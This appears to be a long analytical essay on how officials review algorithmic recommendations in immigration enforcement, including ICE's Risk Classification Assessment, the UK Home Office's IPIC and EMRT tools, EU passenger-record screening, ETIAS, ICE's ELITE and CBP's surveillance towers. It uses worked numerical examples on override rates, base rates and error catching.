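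Suppose the software recommends detention for 92 of every 100 people and refers the other 8 to a supervisor, who releases 4. To keep the release rate at 10%, officers and supervisors would have to override 6 of the 92 detention recommendations, or about 6.5%, compared with about 2% in the RCA's first 17 months.

Hausman used a regression discontinuity in time, a method that looks for a sudden jump at a known date. In its simplest form, the model is:

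release rate = a + b × after + trend + error

Here "after" is 0 for decisions before the edit and 1 for decisions after it. The trend captures gradual change, and b is the jump at the cutoff. Simply comparing several years before and after the edit would be misleading. For example, in *Declaration of David Hausman*, sworn evidence for a lawsuit, Hausman (2020) calculated that the New York field office released about 16% of people before the edit and under 2% after it. But his yearly counts show that the office's release rate fell from 26% in 2014 to 6% in 2015, long before the edit.

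The jump shows the effect of the edit only if the release rate would otherwise have continued smoothly through early June 2017. This requires that nothing else affecting releases, including the kinds of people ICE was arresting, changed at the same time, and that officers did not hurry or delay decisions to get them onto one side of the date. The model must also fit the existing trend correctly, which is difficult because overrides were already rising quickly that spring.

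The executive order and the enforcement memos do not by themselves undermine the result, because they came months earlier and would mostly show up in the trend. It would be a bigger problem if, on the day it updated the software, ICE had also told supervisors to stop releasing people. The jump would then combine the effects of the instruction and the recommendation.

Hausman notes that ICE's data contained no demographic information, so he could not examine whether removing the release recommendation affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others. ICE changed the flight risk scores at the same time, and he could not separate the effects of the two changes. He still considers the evidence strong that the removal led officers to detain more people, and he argues that an agency should make such policy changes openly.

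### Why officers so rarely chose release

Hausman found that ICE staff overrode release recommendations well over half the time before the edit, but almost never overrode detention recommendations. He knew of no study of criminal bail in which judges were so unwilling to reject advice to detain. The override rate for release recommendations is higher than the one third in the inspectors' early figures, and New York's records suggest that it rose over time. In 2014, the software recommended release for 234 people there with two low risk levels, and ICE released 179 people in that group. In early 2017, it recommended release for 148, but ICE released only 33 in the whole year. So at least 24% of the release recommendations for this group in 2014, and at least 78% of those in early 2017, did not lead to release.

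The law explains part of the asymmetry. About 18% of the people in Koulish and Evans's data were in mandatory detention on criminal or security grounds, and almost 55% were in expedited removal or another fast procedure. Officers had little or no lawful choice in many of these cases, so a low override rate is weak evidence of how they used their judgment. But the law can't account for all the detention. In 2018, the New York office denied release in 1,854 cases that ICE had not marked as mandatory, according to Hausman.

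The same records can be used to test whether officers defer to the software. In 2018, the New York office decided whether to detain 163 people rated low for both flight risk and risk to public safety. The RCA recommended detention for 19 and left the other 144 to a supervisor. ICE detained 158 of the 163 without bond and released 5. Even if all 5 were among the 144, supervisors detained the other 139 without a recommendation to do so. The software normally recommends detention when it finds that the law requires it, so most of the 144 were probably eligible for release.

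Supervisors had earlier decided differently when the software made no recommendation. According to the inspectors' national figures from 2012 and 2013, they released 30% of the people in these cases and offered bond to another 29%. Those people generally had higher risk levels than the New York group. Automation bias cannot explain detention when there was no recommendation to follow, though a supervisor may have found release harder to defend without a recommendation that supported it.

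The fall in bond at the New York office is consistent with deference. The RCA last recommended bond there on 13 February 2015. The office made 559 people eligible for bond in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. Supervisors still had the legal power to set bond, and in earlier years they had often done so without a recommendation. They are unlikely to have all changed their minds about bond within a year. They may have treated the missing option as an instruction to stop setting bond, or headquarters may have told them to stop.

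However, officers did not always follow direction from their leaders. The Obama administration built the RCA partly to reduce unnecessary detention, and some ICE agents sued over the administration's enforcement policies in 2012. The officers' union opposed risk assessment because it threatened to reduce officers' power, and a senior DHS official told Koulish and Evans that field administrators had resisted it too. Staff overrode the tool's lenient recommendations much more often than its harsh ones. This is a form of selective adherence, which means following machine advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes.

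Even officers with no hostility to immigrants may prefer detention, because a supervisor who approves a release may be held responsible if the person then commits a serious crime. When ICE detains someone who would have attended every hearing, nobody observes the mistake. Koulish and Calvo suggest that fear of public outcry can make officers more cautious about low-risk cases.

No single explanation fits all of this evidence. Officers' preferences best explain why overrides went mostly in one direction, while the sudden changes in 2015 and 2017 suggest that management influenced decisions through the software and perhaps through other orders. Hausman suggests that officers may have almost never overridden detention recommendations because they lacked independence. Supervisors blocked more releases after June 2017, which is consistent with this. But after 2017, the software, the administration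 and many officers all favoured detention, so the data cannot show how much each contributed.

This also makes later override rates hard to interpret. The Intercept (2020), in an article on a lawsuit that called the process an algorithmic rubber stamp, reported that the New York office had departed from the tool's recommendations less than 1% of the time since 2017. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 3% of the people whom the RCA recommended for detention, according to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*. A law journal article from the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA, 2026) calls this "blind reliance". That may be right, but override rates would also be low if officers read the whole file and wanted to release the person but lacked the authority to do so.

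### What choice officers have had since 2025

In July 2025, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, introduced a mandatory detention policy that removed much of the remaining discretion. According to a letter to the administration from the Office of Rep. Jayapal (2026), he told staff to treat people who had entered the country between ports of entry as if they were still seeking admission at the border, however long ago they had arrived. Under custody guidance from ICE (2026), these people "may not be released from ICE custody" unless DHS grants them parole, a temporary permission it can give for urgent humanitarian reasons or significant public benefit.

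Under the guidance, the only people who still get an ordinary custody decision are those whom the government had admitted and now wants to deport, such as someone who overstayed a visa. Officers' freedom to release a person therefore depends mainly on how that person entered. Elena Ruiz, the invented woman with no criminal record, could not get ordinary release if she had last crossed the border between ports of entry. Her family, her lawyer and her risk levels would make no difference unless they helped her obtain parole. Marco Silva, despite his drink-driving arrest, could still receive an individual decision if he had entered on a visa.

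The many rulings against the policy may not have restored officers' discretion. A ruling in one detainee's case can lead to a bond hearing or release, but it does not necessarily change officers' instructions for processing others. If the Supreme Court rejects the policy, officers will regain the legal power to release many more people, though New York's supervisors rarely used that power in 2018.

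ICE was detaining 66,978 people on 9 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Non-Detained Docket (NDD)*. It is unclear whether ICE still runs the RCA when it books people in. The AILA article discusses the tool in the present tense, but its figures stop at fiscal year 2023. If ICE does still use the RCA, officers' agreement with its detention recommendations would show little about their judgment in cases where the policy requires detention.

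## How UK caseworkers accept or reject an algorithm's recommendation

UK Home Office caseworkers must explain why when they reject a recommendation from the department's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC), but not when they accept one. ICE set a similar rule for its officers, and its records show how often they still disagreed with the RCA. Most of the evidence about IPIC, by contrast, comes from internal documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained through freedom of information requests, and it covers the tool's design more than how caseworkers use it.

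The requests took a year, and the Home Office disclosed the documents, including training materials, only after a complaint to the regulator, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. The Home Office still would not specify which actions IPIC can recommend, arguing that migrants would "game" the system by submitting false information. Privacy International replies that nobody could do this just by knowing what kinds of recommendation exist, which seems right. The Home Office would have a better case for withholding the exact conditions of a rule, because a person who knew that a current address triggered a recommendation might stop reporting one.

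### From business rule to recommendation

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in the UK, quotes the Home Office's description of IPIC in a decision on one of these requests. The tool is part of a "Business Rules" programme, which is meant to save staff from having to look for their next case. Each business rule sets conditions for including or excluding records and produces a recommendation on which immigration action a caseworker should consider next. A rule starts with the widest possible pool of records, which the department can then narrow.

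Suppose a rule recommends that a caseworker consider removal for anyone who has lost their last appeal and has an address on file, unless they have an open application. Grace Mensah, a hypothetical applicant, lost her appeal in January and made a new application in March, but a clerk attached it to someone else's record. The rule therefore includes her, and the recommendation is wrong even though the rule worked as written. To find the mistake, her caseworker would have to search for the missing application or ask Mensah's lawyer, because the fields that the rule used are consistent with each other and rereading them would not reveal it.

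Privacy International reports thousands of cases in which Home Office records showed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

According to the disclosed documents, IPIC draws on data about detention, health and vulnerabilities as well as appeals and addresses. It also uses information from the GPS devices that some people must wear or carry as a condition of immigration bail. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* also lists nationality, criminal convictions and "associations data", which link a person to others who have had contact with the criminal justice system. Officials collected some of this data for other purposes. A note about someone's health, for example, may date from a medical check in detention, and a caseworker who sees it years later may not know whether it is still true.

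The recommendations can lead to detention, removal, voluntary departure, the denial of services or a referral to another government department. Training materials also mention bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens living in the UK could keep their right to stay after Brexit. The same accept or reject step covers all these decisions, but they need very different amounts of checking, because a wrong removal can be almost impossible to undo, while a wrong referral may cause someone a month of anxiety.

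IPIC also helps staff decide which cases to handle first, and they can filter cases by ten criteria, including location and nationality. Filtering by nationality can be practical, for instance when the Home Office has arranged a removal flight to one country. Privacy International objects that it may amount to direct discrimination and that the department appears to lack adequate safeguards or a justification for it. Rejecting individual recommendations does little to prevent this, because every recommendation a team accepts may be correct even if the team works through one nationality first. A caseworker who handles one file at a time will not see that people of other nationalities in the same position are being left alone.

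### The cost of rejecting

Privacy International found that IPIC requires caseworkers to give an explanation only when they reject a recommendation, and gives them longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. It calls these differences "design nudges".

Neither difference takes away any authority, since a caseworker could in principle reject everything she sees. But rejecting costs more effort, and a simple model shows how this can change her decisions. Let p be the probability, in her own judgment, that a recommendation is wrong. Suppose she considers it equally bad to accept a wrong recommendation and to reject a right one, and would spend b minutes of work to avoid either mistake. If writing an explanation takes c minutes, rejecting is worth the effort only when:

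p × b - (1 - p) × b > c

which simplifies to:

p > 1/2 + c / (2b)

If the caseworker doesn't have to write an explanation, c is 0 and she rejects any recommendation she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If the explanation takes 10 minutes and she would spend 40 minutes to avoid a mistake, the threshold rises to 62.5%, so she accepts a recommendation that she thinks has a 60% chance of being wrong. If a backlog and a daily target reduce the time she is willing to spend to 12 minutes, she rejects a recommendation only if she is about 92% sure it is wrong. If they reduce it to 10 minutes or less, she never rejects anything.

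Real caseworkers do not calculate like this, and many would reject a clearly wrong removal recommendation however long the form took. The model is most realistic for cases of mild doubt. It also omits a possibly larger effect on whether caseworkers check the file at all. Checking is useful mainly if it might lead to a rejection, so a caseworker who knows she has no time to write one up has less reason to open the file. She may then truthfully report that she had no doubts. A rejection also exposes her to criticism because it must include reasons, which a supervisor can dispute, while an acceptance includes none.

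The effect of the different time limits is less clear. Accepting a recommendation may start the next step in a case, such as sending a letter, which could explain why the tool stops allowing changes sooner after an acceptance. But a mistaken acceptance also begins to affect someone at that point. If Mensah's lawyer sends proof of the new application a week after the caseworker accepted the recommendation, the caseworker may have to correct the decision by a slower route outside the tool. She would have had longer to change a mistaken rejection.

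Asking caseworkers to explain rejections can help the Home Office identify failing rules, and may discourage rejections based on favouritism or prejudice. Explanations of acceptances would mostly repeat the conditions of the rule, and busy staff would soon paste in the same sentence each time. The department could avoid some of this by asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances, or by letting caseworkers reject a recommendation by choosing from a list.

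ICE officers also had to justify only their disagreements with the algorithm, but this rarely stopped them when they wanted to refuse someone bond, which suggests that the extra effort is a weak deterrent. The requirement probably matters more when the recommendation matches what the reviewer's job already encourages. When an enforcement caseworker receives a recommendation to consider removal, accepting it is the default and also serves their target and the purpose of their job, while they may have only a vague doubt as a reason to reject it.

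### The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool

The Home Office also uses software to review the GPS tracking of people on immigration bail. Every three months, officials have to decide whether tracking a person is still appropriate, and the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) recommends an answer. The department used it for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*.

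The tool first calculates a "harm score", which sets the minimum time a person must wear an ankle tag. At each review, it can recommend whether the person should keep the tag or move to a non-fitted device. The person carries this tracker and must use it to submit biometric information several times a day. The reviewer accepts or rejects the recommendation.

Privacy International says reviewers have no broader discretion than this. They usually choose between two devices that both track a person's location, so a reviewer who thinks the person no longer needs tracking has no obvious way to record that in the tool. The harm score also determines the total time a person spends on the two devices. Privacy International argues that this step appears to be solely automated, because the software sets the length of time before a human makes a decision.

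In an invented case, Daniel Osei's score requires him to wear an ankle tag for at least twelve months. At his second review, after six months, the tool recommends that he keep it. The reviewer has read a doctor's letter about the tag's effect on his mental health and wants to reject the recommendation. If the Home Office treats the twelve-month minimum as binding, she can't, and her power to reject is one of the pseudo-options that Sterz and colleagues describe. If it doesn't, she can move him to another device, but this might not correct the score, which could still affect how long he stays on that device.

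The recommendation can also be wrong because of how the tool treats missing data. Privacy International found an unpublished policy that seems to count any period when a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail conditions. The EMRT then uses these breaches to assess whether the person has complied. A tag can lose contact because its wearer wants to hide or because its battery has died. Suppose Osei's tag loses its signal on six nights in a basement flat. A reviewer who sees six breaches would reasonably think he should keep the tag. If she could see that the tag lost contact at the same address every night and regained it each morning, she would probably send an engineer.

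The number of reviewers and the time they spent on each file would be better evidence of careful checking than the total number of reviews. Over 80 calendar days, or about 57 working days, 1,700 reviews is about 30 per working day. One full-time reviewer would have had around 15 minutes for each, while a team of five would have had over an hour.

The Home Office did not carry out a separate data protection impact assessment for the EMRT. It relied on the one for IPIC, saying that the two tools work in similar ways. Such an assessment is supposed to identify the risks of using people's data and ways to reduce them. Both tools have a person accept or reject their output, but Privacy International describes only the EMRT as using a score that fixes the length of tracking. People assessing IPIC would have had no reason to consider who could correct that score.

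### Red, amber and green visa applications

An earlier Home Office tool influenced officials without recommending a decision. From 2015 to 2020, the department used a streaming tool to sort visa applications. It rated each one red, amber or green for risk, based on nationality and other factors, according to an article on the immigration law website EIN. Officials could still grant or refuse an application with any rating. But the point of sorting applications by risk is to treat them differently, and closer scrutiny can lead to more refusals even when the applications are equally good.

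Suppose 1,000 people from each of two countries apply for visas, and 100 in each group have submitted a false document. The tool rates the first country red and the second green. Officials find 80 of the false documents in the red group, which they check thoroughly, and 30 in the green group, which they check quickly. Every refusal is correct, but the first country's refusal rate is 8% and the second's is 3%. If the department used those rates to set the next year's ratings, they would seem to confirm that the first country was riskier, although the rates differed only because officials had checked its applications more thoroughly.

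Asking officials to justify each decision would not reveal this problem, because they would have a good reason for every refusal. To find it, an auditor would have to check a random sample of green applications as thoroughly as red ones. This error is harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong recommendation, because she receives no specific output to reject.

In 2020, under threat of litigation, the Home Office agreed to withdraw the tool, which Privacy International describes as an algorithm that discriminated between certain nationalities. The Home Office still uses nationality to sort cases, as IPIC's filters show. It is also testing or using another colour-coded tool, which flags possible sham marriages with a red or green light, according to *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), published by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group.

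IPIC may be hard to understand mainly because the Home Office keeps its rules secret. The EIN article attributes the difficulty to IPIC being more sophisticated than the streaming tool, but the Home Office describes rules that include or exclude records, and such rules can be quite simple. If secrecy is the main obstacle, the department could make the tool much easier to oversee by showing caseworkers which conditions a case met. Mensah's caseworker would then see "no open application" among the reasons and know what to check. A trained model like the Hurricane Score is harder to explain in this way.

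### Whether caseworkers are rubber-stamping

Privacy International asks what would stop officials pressed by targets and backlogs from "rubberstamping" recommendations, since rejecting them takes much more work. The Home Office replies that a person reviews each recommendation. That review does not rule out rubberstamping, because a caseworker can look at every recommendation and still approve almost all of them without opening a file.

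Privacy International has good evidence that the Home Office made accepting a recommendation easier than rejecting one. It has weaker evidence that caseworkers accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It infers this from the system's design and from unclear guidance, and says only that the documents "seemingly" reveal such a practice. The Home Office's reply is even weaker as evidence of meaningful oversight, because it describes a step in the procedure but not what happens during it.

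The share of recommendations that caseworkers reject would be a useful first measure of oversight, especially if the Home Office published separate figures for detention, bail conditions and other actions. But as with ICE's override rates, a low share would not show whether caseworkers were missing errors.

To find that out, the department could have experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of cases again, with plenty of time and without seeing the recommendation. Suppose that IPIC makes 10,000 recommendations and caseworkers reject 300 of them. The second review finds that 240 of the rejections were right. It also examines 500 of the 9,700 acceptances and finds that 50 of those recommendations, or 10%, were wrong. This suggests about 970 wrong acceptances in total, so the error-catch rate would be:

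240 / (240 + 970) ≈ 20%

Even this would be too favourable if the second group relied on the same faulty records. They would miss Mensah's application, as her first caseworker did, unless they also contacted her or her lawyer.

Computer logs could also show whether caseworkers opened the file before accepting a recommendation, and for how long. Accepting within seconds might be reasonable for a routine letter but would be hard to defend for detention. To test the effect of the explanation rule separately, the Home Office could ask randomly chosen teams for a short reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation. If those teams rejected more recommendations, and the second review found that most of the additional rejections were right, the extra effort of rejecting had been suppressing corrections. If their rejections did not change, Privacy International's concern about this nudge would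 be much weaker. None of these figures would help a migrant game the system, because they don't reveal the conditions in a rule.

In a study published on 27 October 2026, Chiusi calls IPIC "opaque" and criticises officials for citing national security to refuse or redact disclosures about immigration technology. The study draws on expert interviews, existing research and Home Office documents released under freedom of information law. These methods are better suited to identifying the department's tools than to measuring how caseworkers use them. Chiusi recommends a robust public register of government AI tools and strict regulation of high-risk uses before deployment. The register would have to include the Home Office's rejection rates to settle the argument about them.

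Privacy International complained to the ICO about both tools on 18 August 2025. The group argues that the Home Office has not shown why it needs so much personal data, and that the human review of the tools' outputs appears inadequate under data protection law. Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating. After an earlier complaint from the group, the ICO had found that the Home Office failed to assess how intrusive continuous GPS tracking was for people who might be vulnerable. That finding was about the tracking itself, so it does not show how the ICO would judge the software that recommends who stays on a tag.

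Privacy International asked for an order to stop all processing of personal data through IPIC and the EMRT, or at least to make it comply with the law. If the Home Office had to stop using IPIC, caseworkers would go back to searching for cases themselves, guided by their own habits and preferences, and perhaps without recording why they chose one person over another. An order to comply could leave the tool in place, and the order's value would then depend on whether the Home Office also had to change what caseworkers must do to accept a recommendation.

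## Systems that choose whom officers look at

The RCA and IPIC give officers recommendations about people who already have a file. Other software works earlier, selecting from a large population the few people an officer will look at. EU countries screen airline passengers this way, ICE maps people it might arrest, and camera towers alert US border agents to people crossing open country. An officer can reject the software's selections but has no list of the people it missed.

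### From a booking to a hit

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR), which can include the itinerary, contact and payment details, and baggage. Under the EU's PNR Directive, airlines send these records to a national Passenger Information Unit 24 to 48 hours before departure. The European Commission (2020) explains in a review of the directive that this gives police time to prepare.

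The unit's software compares each passenger with databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for. It also checks the booking against rules that describe suspicious travel, which are meant to find people the police don't already know about but whose journeys resemble those of past offenders. The Commission's examples of warning signs include booking through a travel agency that police associate with traffickers, taking a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would, and carrying luggage that does not suit the length of the stay.

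An analyst must review every hit before the unit passes it on. Suppose a traveller named Maria Santos books a flight to Frankfurt, and the police are looking for a different woman with the same name. The analyst sees that their dates of birth differ and discards the hit, and Santos never hears about it. If the dates had matched, the analyst would have alerted the border police, who would have checked Santos's passport on arrival and decided what to do.

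The directive allows this screening only to fight terrorism and serious crime, not to control immigration, but the two overlap at the airport. In 2025, German border police and customs officers acted on 458 alerts to refuse entry after the unit had forwarded a hit, according to a government answer to parliament (Bundestag, *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025*, 2026).

### ETIAS and the national units

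The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) would also screen travellers for immigration risk. People from 59 visa-free countries would have to apply online before a short visit, and the system would assess whether they pose a security, illegal immigration or public health risk, as the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC) explains in *European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS)*.

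ETIAS is not yet in operation. The EU had planned to start it in the last quarter of 2026 but postponed it indefinitely in August, according to Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026). Corry's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026) reported that in mid-October ETIAS still had no launch date and its application portal had not opened.

The 2018 regulation that created ETIAS sets out how it should work. Applicants state their occupation and education, among other details, and answer questions about criminal convictions and stays in conflict zones. The software compares each application with police and border databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules. The watchlist covers people the authorities suspect of a serious crime and, as Yang and colleagues note, people the authorities have reasonable grounds to believe will commit one. If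 there is no hit, the system issues the authorisation automatically.

If there is a hit, staff at a Central Unit in Frontex, the EU's border agency, check whether it concerns the applicant. If it does, or if they can't tell, they send the application to the National Unit of the country responsible for it. An officer there examines the case and grants or refuses the authorisation.

The Central Unit's check is well suited to watchlist hits, where the likely mistake is confusing two people, but it can do little about a bad screening rule. Suppose a rule flags unemployed men in their twenties from a particular city because many earlier visitors of that description overstayed. The Central Unit would confirm that an applicant fits the rule, and only the National Unit would consider whether he is likely to overstay. The regulation forbids the National Unit to refuse him automatically because of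 the rule, so its officer needs other information about him. She may ask for documents or an interview, but if she is short of time, she may have little except his form and the software's flag.

### What the Court of Justice required of human review

The main European judgment on such screening is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), which began as a challenge to Belgium's passenger name record (PNR) law. The Court upheld the EU's PNR Directive but interpreted it narrowly. The software makes many mistakes because it works with unverified data, and the Court concluded that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check that follows.

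It therefore set conditions for that check. A unit may forward a hit only if an individual review gives grounds for reasonable suspicion. Member states must give analysts clear and objective criteria, provide enough staff and keep records of the reviews. The authorities that receive a hit must, where appropriate, prefer the analyst's conclusion to the software's result.

These conditions reverse the incentives in the RCA and IPIC. ICE officers and Home Office caseworkers have to give reasons for rejecting what the software proposes, but a passenger analyst needs reasons to act on it, and the case ends if she finds none.

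The Court also held that the directive's requirement of "pre-determined" criteria rules out machine learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. It added that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the individual review may become redundant and the passenger may lose an effective way to challenge the result in court.

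The analyst needs a reason she can examine. Suppose a rule flags anyone who buys a ticket less than a day before departure and takes an unusually long route. The analyst sees that the airline cancelled Santos's direct flight that morning, which explains the late purchase and the long route, and discards the hit. If a model had instead calculated a score of 0.83 from two hundred details of the booking, she would not know which facts needed an explanation.

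The ruling leaves it unclear whether a unit could use a model like the Hurricane Score, which learns its weights from past cases but does not change its own criteria, because the weights stay fixed until someone retrains it. The Court's concern about opacity could still apply. That objection would be strong if the model's designers could not explain an individual result, but weak for a model with five inputs and published weights.

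### Why most hits are false

The Court cited the Commission's finding that in 2018 and 2019 at least five out of six people flagged by the software turned out, on review, to be wrong hits. The Commission's percentages give a slightly lower figure for the second year:

| Year | Passengers flagged | Passengers forwarded to the authorities | Share of flagged passengers dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 84% |
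| 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | 81% |

At the 2019 rates, the software flags 5,900 of every million passengers. Analysts forward 1,100 of these hits and dismiss 4,800. If every dismissed hit is a false alarm and every forwarded one is correct, the software wrongly flags only 0.48% of the passengers it should ignore, but about four in five of its hits are wrong.

The explanation is the base rate, which is the share of all passengers who are real targets. When real targets are rare, even a small percentage of everyone else can greatly outnumber them. The share of hits that are correct is:

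s × p / (s × p + f × (1 - p))

Here p is the base rate, s is the share of real targets that the software flags, and f is the share of other passengers that it flags by mistake. Suppose the software catches 90% of real targets and wrongly flags 0.48% of everyone else. Among a million passengers, it would produce these results:

| Base rate | Real targets | Correct hits | False hits | Share of hits that are correct |
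|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 4,795 | 15.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 4,800 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 4,800 | 0.2% |

The software is equally good in every row. In the last row, an analyst would see more than 500 false hits for each correct one, and could be right 99.8% of the time by dismissing every hit. Even if engineers cut the false hits by 90%, there would still be 480 for every 9 correct hits.

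The last row is realistic for the most serious outcomes. In 2025, hits from passenger records led to 982 arrests on entry to Germany, among 176.9 million passengers. That is about one arrest for every 180,000 passengers, counting frequent flyers each time they flew.

The Commission argues from its figures that the system is well targeted, because the units forward the data of so few passengers. The digital rights network European Digital Rights draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*. Five in six hits were wrong, which it considers ample evidence that the screening is unsuitable for its purpose.

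Neither figure settles this. A small share of forwarded passengers is expected when few passengers are wanted, and even a poor system could achieve it. A large share of false hits may be acceptable if an analyst can dismiss each one quickly without harming the passenger. The number of serious offenders the system finds who would otherwise have escaped notice also matters. The Commission offers selected success stories on this point, but the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, objected that a small number of cases has to be seen in light of the mass of data the units process.

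### What the number of dismissed hits can prove

Passenger analysts dismiss four in five hits on review. At the 2019 rates, this reduces the number of passengers whose names reach the authorities from 5,900 to 1,100 per million. ICE staff, by comparison, departed from only 2% of the RCA's early recommendations to detain without bond. Passenger analysts may have rejected a larger share because they had many more obvious mistakes to reject, not necessarily because they were more careful.

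The number of dismissals also cannot show whether analysts dismissed the right hits. Suppose that 1,100 of the 5,900 hits are correct. One analyst forwards all of the correct hits and dismisses the other 4,800. Her colleague also dismisses 4,800 hits but chooses them at random. He forwards about 205 correct hits and 895 false ones, and dismisses about 895 correct hits.

Both analysts dismissed 81% of the hits. The careless analyst has an error-catch rate of 81%, because he dismissed 3,905 of the 4,800 false hits. When reviewers reject most hits, a high error-catch rate is therefore weak evidence of good judgment unless it is reported with the share of correct hits they wrongly dismissed.

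Some dismissed hits may not have been software errors. Airlines don't have to collect a passenger's date of birth for a booking or check that the details are accurate. One member state told the Commission that it had to discard a large majority of its hits because its staff lacked the information to confirm who the passengers were. If Santos's booking contained only her name, an analyst would have to drop the hit whether or not she was the wanted woman. Some units also discard hits on the right person when the alert concerns an offence outside the directive. The dismissed hits are more accurately described as unconfirmed or unusable, although the Court treated them as incorrect.

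Germany's figures give a better idea of accuracy because they include what happened at the airport. In 2025 the software created 247,042 cases, and the unit reviewed them all and forwarded 100,406, or 41%. It counted 76,204 forwarded hits about objects rather than people. If each hit is one case, about 24,000 forwarded cases were about people. In 12,819 of these, or about half, officers met the passenger and confirmed that they were the person in the alert. Some of the others may have been mistakes, but some passengers probably never took their booked flight.

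This evidence still covers only the hits that analysts forwarded. In its answer, the German government did not say how many of the 146,636 dismissed cases involved someone the police were looking for.

It also provides little information about the screening rules, which require more judgment than comparing two dates of birth. Germany had 83 rules in use in October 2025, 17 of which had been running for more than a year, according to an earlier answer, the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025). Rules produced only 4,615 cases in 2025, less than 2% of the total, so a rule could be wrong almost every time without visibly changing the overall figures. The government did not report how many of the 4,615 cases the unit forwarded, or whether any led to an arrest.

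The analysts may have had enough time for simple checks. The German unit had 100 staff in mid-2026. If all of them had only reviewed the previous year's hits, each would have handled about 11 per working day and spent about 40 minutes on each hit. The actual time per hit must have been shorter, because the unit also received 7,120 requests from investigators to search its records. Even ten minutes would be enough to compare two dates of birth, though it may be too little to find out why someone chose a strange route.

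### ELITE

An ICE officer who uses ELITE can start with a map, whereas a passenger analyst in the EU usually starts with one name and one alert. The news site 404 Media, working from internal ICE materials, reported in January 2026 that ELITE creates a dossier on each person as well as the map and the address score. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues write that the tool draws on government databases, private data brokers and the open internet. The EU's Court of Justice wanted to prevent this kind of broad data mining, so EU passenger units may compare bookings only with databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for.

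DHS describes ELITE much more modestly, as a tool that produces "normalized address data". Normalising an address means putting it into a standard format, so that "12 Oak St., Apt 4" and "12 Oak Street #4" count as the same place. An officer visiting a particular person would find this useful and could check the result against the original record.

The two descriptions of ELITE are technically compatible, since software has to standardise addresses before it can map them, but they conflict over what officers use it for. The officers' sworn testimony about "target rich" areas, where ICE believes many people with an "immigration nexus" live, is stronger evidence of that use than a short inventory entry about the tool's purpose. The testimony cannot show how common the practice is nationwide, and the public record contains no figures on that, on ELITE's accuracy or on human review of its leads.

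An address score also measures less than an officer may think. If a score of 80 means that 80 out of 100 such addresses are current, agents who visit 50 of them should expect to find the wrong household at 10. The score does not estimate whether the person is deportable, and someone whose address is certain may have obtained legal status last month. An officer who validates a lead therefore has to check both the address and the immigration record.

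When officers use the map to choose an area, checking each lead is no longer enough. In an invented example, 300 people in the neighbourhood of Eastfield have final removal orders, and the databases hold a current address for 240 of them. In neighbouring Westfield, 400 people have such orders, but the databases hold a current address for only 80, because fewer of them have dealt with the agencies and companies that supply the data. The map shows three times as many targets in Eastfield, although more people with removal orders live in Westfield. An officer could confirm all 240 Eastfield addresses without finding an error, and her checks would not reveal that the choice of neighbourhood depended on who had left records.

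The choice also affects people who are not on the map. If agents go to Eastfield and question other people they meet there, those people come to ICE's attention because of where they live, and they have no score or dossier for a supervisor to correct.

People might catch some mistakes earlier if they could check their own data. ELITE reportedly uses addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services. If the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act covers a federal matching programme, the agency must notify people and let them verify their information before acting against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues could not establish whether the act covers ELITE and found no clear sign that ICE had notified anyone.

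### Surveillance towers

CBP's Autonomous Surveillance Towers, made by the defence company Anduril, monitor stretches of the border with cameras. The software detects people, vehicles and animals, assesses whether an object is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. According to DHS, the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item" of a kind its developers trained it to recognise.

That is a fair description of a single alert. An alert is also easier to check than a passenger hit or an address if the agent can look at the picture and see whether it shows a person or a cow. A false alarm then takes her a few seconds to dismiss.

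Froude objects that the towers, unlike binoculars, do more than extend an agent's sight, because the software also selects what to ignore. Froude's claim that agents depend entirely on the alerts probably goes too far, since agents on patrol can still notice people for themselves. But Froude is right that the towers differ from binoculars. An agent with binoculars chooses where to point them and knows where she has not looked, while one who waits for alerts may take no alerts to mean that nobody is there.

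Suppose 100 groups of people cross a valley in a month. The tower identifies 90 as people and classifies the other 10 as animals, perhaps because they were crawling or partly hidden by brush. Agents check all 90 alerts and confirm that each shows people. Their records contain 90 correct alerts and no errors, so surveillance of the valley looks complete.

The tower may still be an improvement. If agents on patrol would have found only 40 of the 100 groups, the tower has more than doubled the number found. But if CBP moves its patrols elsewhere because the tower seems to miss nothing, it loses the agents who might have noticed the other 10 groups.

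### The people whom the software passes over

In all of these systems, reviewers start work after the software has made its selection. The Commission presents this as a privacy safeguard for air travellers, because nobody looks further at a passenger whose data produce no hit. This benefits millions of people. However, it also means that no analyst will notice a passenger the software should have flagged but did not. ETIAS would go further, giving travellers without a hit an authorisation with no human involvement.

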